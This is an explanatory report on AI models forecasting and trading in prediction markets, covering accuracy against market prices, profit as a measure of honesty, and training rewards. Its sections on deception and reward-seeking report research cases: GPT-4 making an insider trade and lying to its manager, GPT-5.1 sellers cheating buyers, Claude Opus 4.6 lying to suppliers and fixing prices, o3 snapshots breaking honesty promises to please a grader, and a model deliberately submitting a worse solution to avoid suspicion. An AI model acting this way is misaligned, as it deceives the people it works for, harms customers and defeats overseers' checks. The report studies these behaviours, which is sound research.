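Every model forecast less accurately than the market, and without search results none beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. On ordinary sports bets, such as who will win a match, the models scored within 0.004 of the market. Almost all of the gap came from other subjects.

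The average forecast of the four main models (excluding GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had settled) was about as well calibrated as the market price. But it had lower resolution, which is the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. A forecaster who always says 50%, when half the events happen, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Where the gap between the models and the market was large, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of it to public information missing from the search results as to misreading. For one album that went on to sell 61,000 copies, every search service returned sales projections of at most 46,000, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%.

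Stronger models may have caught up with the market. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts by 18 models with the market prices at the time. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat the price by 0.0039 and 0.0033 on a version of the Brier score. These margins are tiny, though larger than chance would easily produce for one model. However, the two models were singled out as top performers from a larger group, which tends to exaggerate their advantage, and Kagan works for Kalshi. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models, questions and evidence. Together they suggest that the best models of mid-2026 were roughly level with market prices, and that the information a model is given can matter as much as the choice of model.

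Professional forecasters were still ahead of AI bots in the latest published results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes four quarterly contests between a team of professionals and a team of the best bots. The professionals won all four, though chance could explain one of the wins. They also ranked above every individual bot on the site in May 2026. In that spring's Metaculus Cup, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but only 54 entrants had answered most of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them.

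On ForecastBench, a separate test where lower scores are better, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101 in October 2025. If models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. All of these results predate the models Tao and colleagues tested, so the superforecasters' lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

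### Why profit is a poor measure of honesty

A model can forecast an event more accurately than the market and still lose money on average by trading on its forecast. Suppose the best offer to buy a Yes contract on Kalshi is 48 cents and the best offer to sell one is 52, so the displayed price is 50%. A model correctly estimates the chance at 53% and buys at 52 cents. Kalshi charges anyone who accepts a standing offer a fee of 7% of the price times one minus the price, here 0.07 × 0.52 × 0.48, or 1.75 cents. The contract costs 53.75 cents including the fee and is worth 53, so the model loses an average of 0.75 cents per trade.

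The model could instead post its own offer to buy at 49 cents. The fee for a posted offer is a quarter as high, and the model would expect to gain about 3.6 cents a contract if buyers and sellers arrived at random. But posting offers carries its usual risks, so the best decision may be not to trade at all, and then a correct forecast never reaches the market.

Profit also doesn't penalise exaggeration. Gu and colleagues give an example in which the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the forecaster says 90%. The forecast is much further from the truth than the price is, yet each contract the forecaster buys earns 10 cents on average. A forecaster that honestly said 60% would earn the same amount by buying the same contract. Both bet in the right direction, and for a fixed number of contracts at a fixed price, profit depends only on the direction.

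The size of the bet can bring accuracy back in, but only partly. Write p for the forecast, q for the price and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the trader buys 2(p − q) contracts and the market is deep enough for the price to stay put. Its profit is then

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(y − q)² − (y − p)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the price's squared error minus the forecast's. The last part is the squared difference between the forecast and the price, which is never negative. In the example, the trader buys 0.8 contracts and makes 8 cents on average. The part in brackets subtracts 8 cents because the forecast is less accurate than the price, and the last part adds 16 cents because the two differ.

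Gu and colleagues prove a general version of this for any proper scoring rule. In an automated market maker built on such a rule, the price rises as the trader buys, and the extra cost exactly cancels the disagreement term. Profit then equals the improvement in accuracy, which is why the LMSR rewards an honest trader. In a deep order book, the trader keeps the disagreement term, so a forecaster less accurate than the market can still make money. In a simulation on past prices, one version of GPT-5.5 forecast worse than the market but returned 16.8%.

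How much a model bets, and on what, can change its results more than its forecasts do. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a trader called Raven-Agent, in which the language model supplies a probability and fixed code chooses the bets and their sizes. The code ranks possible bets by expected return per month and discards those with stale prices, low confidence or too few traders. It stakes a quarter of the amount given by the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest if the forecast is correct. With a forecast of 70% and a price of 60 cents, full Kelly would stake 25% of the account and Raven-Agent about 6%. The code also blocks any order that would exceed its risk limits, whatever the model recommends.

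Wang and colleagues replayed the same archived Polymarket forecasts under five trading rules.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| Larger stakes on larger disagreements | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 only if the disagreement exceeds five points | 48 | −9.3% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 a trade | 42 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's filters and bet sizes | 42 | +15.9% |

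The forecasts were identical in every row, so a ranking by profit would have credited or blamed the model for results that came from the trading rule. The forecasts were also worse than saying 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.329 overall and 0.258 for those that passed the filters. The positive return is fragile because it rests on 42 trades, and the researchers valued the unsettled ones at the market price. A larger replay of 132 trades at $10 each returned 5.9%, which chance could explain.

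Gu and colleagues recommend roughly this approach of staking more when the forecast differs more from the price, but it was ruinous here. Their guarantee covers only forecasters that are more accurate than the price. If the forecasts are poor, the rule puts the most money on the worst of them. Gu and colleagues also tested their method with real money, giving a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%, or 24% without its three best and three worst trades. Gemini 3 Pro had lost 30.5% on the same exchange a few months earlier. The months, the markets and the method of sizing bets all differed, so neither return is strong evidence of how well the model forecasts.

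Trading less can also look like skill. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events and gave each trader $1,000 per event. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and by then old model, lost 2.77% of its money, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. But the model bought 2,077 contracts and the random program bought only 83. The model actually lost less per contract, 5.3 cents compared with 6.2 for the random program.

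More capable models do not always earn higher returns, either. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios of American stocks and Polymarket contracts at live prices for 50 days. Models that ranked high on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, did not trade better than the others.

### Rewarding forecasts during training

A developer who wants honest probabilities can train a model without a market, using a proper scoring rule such as the negative Brier score as the reward. The model forecasts thousands of past questions, the software scores each forecast against the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring forecasts more likely.

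*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 questions, 90% of them synthetic, along with news articles from before each forecast. The best system combined seven training runs and scored 0.190 on recent questions, better than much larger models of the time. It also made $52, a 10% return, on simulated Polymarket bets. The researchers measured profit only on the finished system, so the result is evidence that accurate forecasts can make money, but it doesn't show that training for profit makes forecasts more accurate.

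Xu et al. (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that adding a Brier score to a reward for correct answers improved both accuracy and calibration. They also mention a model with 14 billion weights that matched the accuracy of larger ones and was better calibrated. They caution that one such system has not been tested with real money or against expert forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports similar results from companies. Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions held back from training, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without the special training. Some of the companies' tests are private and use past questions, where leaked outcomes are a constant risk.

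Rewarding a model only for picking the right side works less well. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang, who trained a model to predict which outcome would happen and then let a fixed rule trade on its answers. Training raised accuracy but lowered returns, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%. This is plausibly because a model can often be right by picking the favourite and still lose money by paying too much, like the ordinary traders in Della Vedova's study.

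*Trade-R1* (2026) also used market profit as a reward, training models on Chinese and American stocks. A good return may come from luck instead of sound analysis, and training then reinforces the reasoning that preceded it, whether or not that reasoning was sound. *Trade-R1* therefore also scores whether the evidence, reasoning and decision agree. In a prediction market, if the software stakes $1 on whichever side the model favours, forecasts of 70% and 95% earn the same at a price of 60 cents, so the reward doesn't favour the honest one. Simulated trading against a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) would remove this problem, because the profit there is a proper score, which means that expected profit is highest when the model reports its actual forecast.

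Picking the top scorer in a contest can reward overconfidence even when a proper scoring rule grades each forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with equal probability. Before any toss, the honest forecast for every one is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster that always forecasts two thirds will score about 0.22 if the coin favours heads and 0.33 if it favours tails. That is worse on average, but it wins half the time, and a rival that always forecasts one third wins the other half. The honest forecaster almost never comes first. A developer who keeps whichever model tops the table would therefore tend to select for overconfidence.

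### The same model with and without a stake

A direct test would give one model the same questions, evidence and prices twice and ask for a probability both times, with a stake attached only once. No published study appears to do all of this, but two come close.

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 math and logic questions. In half of the runs, they answered only yes or no. In the other half, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 fictional coins on each prediction at even odds, with instructions to finish with as many coins as possible. They were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. There were only nine runs of each kind, and the difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.089).

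The models that bet improved faster. Their accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points from the first of four rounds to the last, compared with 2.9 for those that didn't bet. This is partly because they started lower, at 75.3% against 79.4%, but they also finished higher, at 87.2% against 82.3%. The overall gain from betting came entirely from predictions about the three older models. For the three newer models, which were right over 90% of the time, betting made almost no difference.

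The size of the bets was more informative. Of 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, 168 were right, compared with 74% of the bets of 1,000 coins or fewer. Todasco concludes that betting makes a model's confidence visible, which is useful if the alternative is a bare yes or no. But bets at even odds can only show which answers a model is surer of, not whether it is 60% or 90% sure. A model that thinks it has a chance p of being right expects to gain (2p − 1) coins for every coin staked, so a larger bet looks better whenever p is above one half. To end with the most coins on average in a single round, it should bet the maximum on as many of its surest answers as the budget allows and one coin on each of the rest. And because the models without bets had no way to express confidence, the experiment can't show that betting reveals more than asking for a probability would.

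Another problem is that Todasco's prompt called the model "a careful forecaster" in one condition and "an expert gambler" in the other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures how much a bettor could earn from inconsistencies among a model's probabilities for related events. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that the user was feeling optimistic, made the probabilities significantly less consistent. A change of role could therefore shift a forecast even without the coins.

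In *ForecastGym*, Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast questions without seeing the market price, then trade on the same questions in a simulation. Trading improved its Brier score by 0.018, though it still trailed the market by 0.010 and made no significant profit. But Gemini had to see the price to trade, and its forecasts moved about halfway towards it. When Tao and colleagues instead averaged the four models' mean forecast equally with the market price, the score improved by 0.019 without any trading, so access to the price is enough to explain all of Gemini's gain.

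## Do AI traders deceive other traders or the people they work for?

A trader who will trade only once under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) does best by moving the price to its own belief. On real exchanges traders can trade repeatedly, and one who plans to trade again may earn more by withholding information or misleading other traders. AI traders also report to people, such as an owner who reads a summary of the day's trades, and a report can be false even when every trade was honest. Researchers have tested both kinds of deception, so far mainly in simulations.

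### Why keeping quiet can pay

Suppose a contract pays $1 if two coins have both landed heads. Ana has seen one coin and Ben the other. The contract trades in an LMSR market with b = 100, and its price starts at 25 cents. Ana's coin landed heads, so she puts the chance at 50%. If she trades at once, she moves the price to 50 cents and expects to make $14.38. Ben can then work out what she saw, so he knows whether the contract will pay and takes the rest of the profit.

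Now suppose Ana waits, and Ben infers nothing from her waiting. If his coin landed tails, he moves the price to zero and she makes nothing. If it landed heads, he moves the price to 50 cents. Ana now knows how both coins landed and buys until the price is almost $1, which earns her $69.31. The two cases are equally likely, so waiting earns her $34.66 on average, more than twice as much as trading at once.

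Waiting helps Ana because the traders are dividing a fixed sum, since the sponsor pays only for the change from the first price to the last. If she trades early, she gives Ben information that he can use to take a larger share. Waiting isn't always profitable. If Ben had seen the same coin as Ana, he would have made the same trade before she did. The bluff in the first section, where a trader pushes the price the wrong way and later reverses, is a more aggressive way to keep information from other traders.

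### When the price reaches the truth anyway

In the example, the price still reaches the truth, but later than it could have. Ostrovsky (2012) proved that this happens for a broad class of contracts, which he called separable. In every equilibrium, where no trader could gain by changing only its own plan, the price of a separable contract approaches the value implied by all the traders' pooled information as trading nears its end. This holds even though the traders plan ahead and may hide what they know.

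If a contract isn't separable, its price can fail to combine what traders know. Suppose a contract pays $1 if two coins match, and Ana sees one coin while Ben sees the other. Whatever they see, each puts the chance of a match at 50%. At a price of 50 cents neither has a reason to trade, although together they know the answer.

The formal definition rules out traps of this kind. Write X(ω) for what the contract pays in state ω, and Π_i(ω) for the states that trader i cannot rule out when ω is true. The contract is non-separable if there are some starting beliefs μ and some price v such that

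E_μ[X | Π_i(ω)] = v for every trader i and every state ω that μ allows,

while X(ω) differs from v in at least one of those states. In words, everyone's private estimate always equals the price, and the price is still wrong. If no such μ and v exist, the contract is separable. Then at any uninformative price, somebody's information points to a different value, and that person can make money by trading. A contract that pays in exactly one state, such as two heads, is separable however the information is divided.

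The theorem requires traders to share the same starting beliefs, reason faultlessly about one another and have as many chances to trade as they need. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) note that a small change in what traders privately know can stop a contract from being separable. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that the price of a separable contract can stay wrong if some traders have only imprecise beliefs and dislike betting on them. Even the starting price, which carries no information, can then affect the final price. They found the same effects in an experiment.

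The theorem also guarantees nothing about the price a week before the close. People who use a market as a forecast usually want the answer before the close, when a patient trader has most reason to withhold information.

### Three AI traders with private signals

Galanis tested the theory with language models. Traders in each market bet on whether an imaginary company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on whether sales had passed a target in each of three countries, with a 50% chance for each. Three traders privately learned different parts of the sales results, and their combined knowledge always settled the question. They each had £1,000 and took turns trading in a fixed order under the LMSR for three, six or nine rounds.

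Because a language model keeps no memory between calls, the prompt in each round repeated the rules, the trades so far and the trader's earlier private notes. It also listed how far trades of various sizes would move the price, so that the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. Galanis varied the starting price, the number of rounds and whether the traders could post public comments. He also told some traders to maximise profit in the current round and others to maximise it over the whole market.

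The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. Eight models, ranging from a small open one to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, formed twelve teams. A second wave of 1,728 markets used the same models, which had been told the main results of the first. In April Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models.

The contracts were separable at all four levels of difficulty, so in theory the price should have reached the true value every time.

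| Level | Each trader knows | Yes wins if | Median price of the correct answer, first wave | Markets ending within £0.10 of the truth, first wave | Same, April models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | one country | at least two targets are met | almost £1 | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| Medium | one country | all three are met (one was not) | almost £1 | 69.3% | 100% |
| Hard | one country | all three are met (all were) | £0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% |
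| Very hard | two countries | exactly two are met (all three were) | £0.50 | 18.7% | 16.7% |

The very hard level is a version of an old logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's face but their own. Each trader sees two targets met and doesn't know about the third, so each starts at 50%. The first trader sets the price at £0.50, from which the others can infer only that it did not see two missed targets. The second trader leaves the price where it is. If the second trader had seen a missed target in country C, it would by now have known the answer and moved the price to £0 or £1. Because it did not move the price, the third trader should conclude that C's target was met. The third trader already knows that A's and B's were met, so it should push the price of Yes to zero.

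The models mostly failed to find the truth in the very hard markets. The newer April models made fewer confident mistakes than the first wave but found the truth no more often. The share of these markets that ended within £0.10 of the wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 10.4%, while the share that ended near £0.50 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%.

A wrong price is poor evidence that anyone lied, because traders who hide nothing can still fail to understand each other. This happens with human traders too. Galanis cites a study of 664 experimental markets in which Page and Siemroth found that prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information.

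When the market allowed public comments, the three traders could together have settled the question at any level if each had written down what it had been told and the others had believed it. But allowing comments made no detectable difference to accuracy, in a test sensitive enough to detect an effect of about 7% of the standard deviation of the error. The traders therefore either did not share what they knew or did not use what the others shared.

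### What the traders wrote, in public and in private

Each trader wrote a private note to itself and, where allowed, a public comment. Galanis measured how similar the two were in meaning and how many more words the private note had. He also had an AI model judge whether each public comment truthfully revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or lied about it.

In 99% of markets, the private notes were longer on average than the public comments, which Galanis describes as hoarding information. The difference in length is weak evidence of deception. The private note was the only reasoning a trader could pass on to its next turn, so even a trader with nothing to hide had good reason to write more there. The AI judge's verdicts measure something closer to what people mean by deception.

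One six-round market at the easy level shows how hard the comments are to interpret. The first trader knew that the target in country A had been met and correctly put the chance of Yes at 75%. It then bought 534 contracts for £465, which drove the price from £0.50 to above £0.99. By its own estimate, the contracts were worth £400.50. It wrote in its private note that the new price was about 0.995, "which is still below my true belief". In its public comment, it said only that by its analysis the chance was well above 50%, without mentioning country A.

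The second trader bought 500 more at a displayed price of £1.00 and commented that the true probability was substantially higher than the price, which is impossible. A strict judge could count that as a lie, but it reads more like a stock phrase. The first trader moved the price far beyond its belief, which is dishonest trading in the sense used here, but apparently it did so because it mixed up which number was larger.

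The second wave gives better evidence, because the same models behaved differently after reading results from the first, including that public comments had no effect on accuracy. The gap in length between private and public messages grew by 14.9 words. Galanis's statistical model ranks comments from truthful through withholding to lying, and its coefficient for the extra information is 0.861. With that information, the odds that a comment was withholding or lying were about 2.4 times as high, and so were the odds that it was lying. If half of the comments had been truthful before, only about 30% would be afterwards.

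The models may have decided that sharing was pointless. The heading of the added text, which included the words "Strategic Context", may also have encouraged them to treat the comments as part of a contest. Galanis used the same model versions in both waves but ran one wave after the other instead of assigning markets to them at random, so something else could have changed in between. The extra information did not make the markets more accurate.

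Across all markets, the traders were most truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end. The same pattern appears in markets that the traders knew would last nine rounds, so planning doesn't seem to explain it. A trader that planned ahead might hide its signal until its last trade, when telling the truth can no longer hurt it, but in those markets the last trade comes in round 9. The table converts Galanis's coefficients for those markets into odds of a more deceptive comment, relative to round 1.

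| | First turn | Second turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1.00 (round 1) | 0.89 (round 4) | 0.83 (round 7) |
| Trader 2 | 0.68 (round 2) | 0.85 (round 5) | 0.94 (round 8) |
| Trader 3 | 0.52 (round 3) | 0.54 (round 6) | 0.62 (round 9) |

If the traders were planning ahead, each row should drop sharply at the last turn. Only trader 1's row falls, and only slightly, while the other two traders became less truthful. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 stand out because trader 3 always moves in them, and trader 3 was the most truthful throughout. Galanis suggests that the models were matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning backwards from the end. Trader 3's place in the order may be a simpler explanation. At the medium level, for instance, trader 3 was always the one who knew about the missed target.

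The models often withheld information from their rivals, but there is little sign that they planned to profit from it later. Telling them to maximise profit over the whole market had no measurable effect on how the judge graded their comments. The text analysis covers the January models, and newer ones may plan better.

### Deceiving an employer or a customer

Traders don't normally owe their rivals an explanation, so misleading an employer is more serious. In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 play a stock trader at an imaginary firm. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and a colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it bought the shares in about three quarters of the runs. In roughly nine out of ten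 of those, it gave the manager a false reason for the trade, and it usually repeated that reason when asked directly.

The result shows that a model can hide the reason for a trade from the person it works for, even when nobody has instructed it to lie. But we can't infer how often current models would do this, because Apollo built the scenario to put the model under pressure and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

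Researchers have found it easier to measure whether a newer model cheats its customers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market in which sellers know more than buyers, as mechanics and doctors do. Four sellers and four buyers, all played by GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a big problem or a small one, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and fixed both. Buyers paid whether or not the treatment worked, and gained $10 if it did.

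A seller could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment) or by charging the high price for the cheap treatment (overcharging). The researchers gave the sellers different objectives in their prompts. The table shows the results when buyers could not recognise a seller from one round to the next or check which treatment they had received. The figures for people come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

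| Sellers | Undertreated | Overcharged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective given | 99.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% |

People cheated often but not always, whereas the model cheated nearly all the time or hardly at all, depending on one sentence in the prompt. Letting buyers recognise sellers helped only a little; undertreatment by sellers with no stated objective fell to 86.7%. The buyers were partly to blame, because they chose mainly on price and kept returning to cheap sellers who had cheated them.

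The rate for sellers with no objective is the most worrying, because nobody had told them to be selfish. But the prompt still nudged them with instructions to stay in character, find a strategy and plan ahead, and a statement that they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. It also called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B". A model might treat this as a game in which cheating is allowed, and behave differently with a customer it believed to be real.

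The company Andon Labs tests AI agents in a more lifelike setting by having them run businesses. In its Vending-Bench test, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock and answering emails. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund but not sent it, lied to suppliers and coordinated prices with the operators of competing machines. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. These episodes were picked from long transcripts, so they show that the model could behave this way but not how often it did.

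### What training for reward can teach

All of these experiments changed only the prompt, not the model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, teaches a model to pursue whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

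This is hard to measure because a model will usually act the same way whether it is trying to please its grader or to do what its developers intended. To separate these motives, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave them different beliefs. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognise a test.

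Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor. The researchers ran this test on two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken early and late in a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
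|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed that honesty scored well. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests, though the size of the increase varied by test. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised its sensitivity to the grader's supposed wishes from 33 to 86 points.

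Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

None of this involved trading, and released models go through safety training that these snapshots lacked. But the results are relevant to using market profit as a training reward. If the grader scores only profit, a model may learn that reporting honestly to its owner earns no reward, or even reduces it. The 9% figure suggests that a grader that also scores honesty could help a lot. But a model of this kind is honest because it expects to be scored, so it may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is checking.

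### How much of this carries over to real markets

In Galanis's markets, each trader received a relevant fact that few or no others had. AI traders on Kalshi or Polymarket mostly read the same public news and data, so they usually have less to hide. One exception is a trader with inside information, such as one that can read its owner's confidential files. A busy market also has far more than three traders, so if one keeps quiet, another will probably supply the information. The experiment more closely resembles a thin market, where one well-informed trader may be the only source.

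Lying in comments may matter less than the experiment suggests, because a bot can trade without posting any. But a bot can still hide information through the timing and size of its orders, and it can do so automatically. Programs may also learn to hold back together. Galanis cites simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs trained by reinforcement learning colluded, which made the market less efficient.

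The market for treatments also differs from a prediction market in that the seller profits directly from the buyer's ignorance. Settlement on a prediction market punishes some false trades, but nothing in Erlei and Meub's basic market punished a false diagnosis.

Settlement doesn't protect the owner of an AI trader in this way. The owner can check the trader's report against the exchange's record to see which contracts it bought, when and at what price, but the record doesn't show why. A trader that followed a confidential tip or copied another wallet could say it had relied on public polling, and the contract would pay the same. The manager in Apollo's simulation is in the same position.

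### Were the models only following instructions?

There is a good case that most of these models did roughly what they were prompted to do. Galanis told his traders to maximise their payoff, warned them that others might try to manipulate prices, and invited them to post the reasoning they wanted everyone to know. A trader that keeps its signal to itself under those rules isn't obviously dishonest, just as a poker player isn't dishonest for hiding a good hand. Andon Labs told its models to do whatever it took. The only objective of Erlei and Meub's selfish sellers was their own payoff. On this view, the experiments measure obedience, and anyone who wants a trader to be honest should say so in the prompt.

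This explanation fits the second-wave traders, who became less forthcoming when told that comments made no difference. It fits less well with GPT-5.1's sellers, who undertreated almost every time without being given an objective. It fits badly with GPT-4's false reports, because the manager they deceived had not asked for them. In the o3 experiment, the late snapshot usually broke its promise even though it had learned from documents describing its developers' preference for honesty.

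Even where the explanation is right, it should give little reassurance to anyone trading against these models, because people who set up an AI trader usually want it to make money, and *Prediction Arena* told its models to do so. An instruction to be fair can also reduce a model's profit. In Erlei and Meub's experiment, when buyers couldn't check the treatment or recognise the seller, GPT-5.1 sellers told to care about fairness roughly broke even, while selfish ones made $1.31 a round. When buyers could see which treatment they had received, which made overcharging impossible, the fair sellers made $0.85 a round and the selfish ones $0.54.

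## What happens when many AI traders make the same mistakes?

A market price can be wrong even if every trader is honest about its beliefs. Prices are useful partly because they combine many judgements, so one trader's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. But copies of one AI model, or different models that learned from much the same text, may all overestimate together, making the price too high.

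### How many forecasters are ten copies worth?

Suppose N forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and write r for the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. At r = 0 their errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they are identical. If σ² is the variance of one forecaster's error, the average of all N forecasts has an error variance of

σ² (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average of n independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

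n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Ten traders whose errors correlate at 0.70 are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.40, they are equivalent to 10/4.6, or about 2.2. Adding more traders hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. A thousand traders at 0.70 are still equivalent to only about 1.4. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

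The formula describes a simple average, but a market gives more weight to traders who bet more money. One well-funded trader with independent information can bet against ten mistaken copies, correct the price, and expect to profit. Shared errors are therefore most harmful in thin markets, which may have no such trader, and in markets where most of the money follows the same few models.

### A market made of one model

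Begin, Gho and colleagues (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, 2026) filled a prediction market with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The market used a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with b = 100. Its questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer.

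Each copy started with $100. It saw the current price and stated an answer with a confidence level. If its confidence was higher than the price, the software staked a share of its money equal to the gap. Each question had three rounds of trading, and gains and losses carried over through 50 questions.

The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. A market of ten copies favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while one copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. That gap is well within the margin of error, so the market wasn't clearly worse, but the nine extra traders didn't improve its accuracy. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies all scored between 66.0% and 69.6%, with no clear trend.

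Begin and colleagues attribute much of the agreement to preference training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards the answers that people or an automated grader preferred. They compared three models before and after this training.

| Model | Correlation of errors | Ten copies are worth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.56 → 0.80 | 1.7 → 1.2 | 64.4% → 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 → 0.75 | 1.9 → 1.3 | 67.9% → 78.1% |
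| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 → 0.64 | 3.8 → 1.5 | 54.3% → 58.8% |

The Princeton model shows the largest increase in correlation but is the weakest evidence. Before preference training it did little better than chance, and mostly random answers are barely correlated. In the other two cases, the increase is not entirely bad. Preference training seems to make a model answer a question the same way each time, and the larger Tulu model also became ten points more accurate. A market would probably do better with ten copies of the trained version than with ten of the untrained one, but nine of the trained copies would add very little.

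Making the copies answer more randomly is a poor remedy. At the highest level of randomness tested, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, to 61.9%. Assigning the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no detectable loss of accuracy.

Using different models reduced the correlation between errors further. Across four model families, errors correlated at 0.68 between runs of the same model and at 0.40 between runs of different models. At the lower correlation, ten traders are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, up from 1.4. The models answered alone, so these figures show that the families err on somewhat different questions, but not that a mixed market forecasts better.

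### Traders instructed to bet against the truth

Begin and colleagues also told some of the ten traders to work out the right answer and bet against it. For comparison, they ran debates in which honest and adversarial copies read each other's arguments before giving a final answer.

| Honest traders | Adversarial traders | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
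| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when at least half of the participants were honest, but the market did better when most were adversarial. A likely reason is that debaters lose nothing by making a misleading argument, while a trader who backs the wrong answer loses money and has less to bet on the next question. This is some of the more direct evidence that stakes can limit the damage dishonest AI traders do. Even so, a market with an adversarial majority was much less accurate than a single honest copy. The market figure in the top row is identical to the one for ten honest traders, so one of them may be an error.

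In another version, the software made adversaries skip a bet whenever the right answer already cost more than 65 cents. They skipped about 45% of their bets, and accuracy with eight adversaries rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves, because betting against a market that strongly favors one answer is expensive. But the adversaries skipped bets because of a rule the researchers wrote, and that rule relied on the answer key. The copies also claimed 90% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right, which made them bet heavily and made it more expensive to bet against them. Begin and colleagues therefore treat the improvement as an upper bound.

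### Do current models share their errors?

Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the models people now use for trading, and one would expect models to make the same mistakes on a test of common misconceptions. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found shared errors among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

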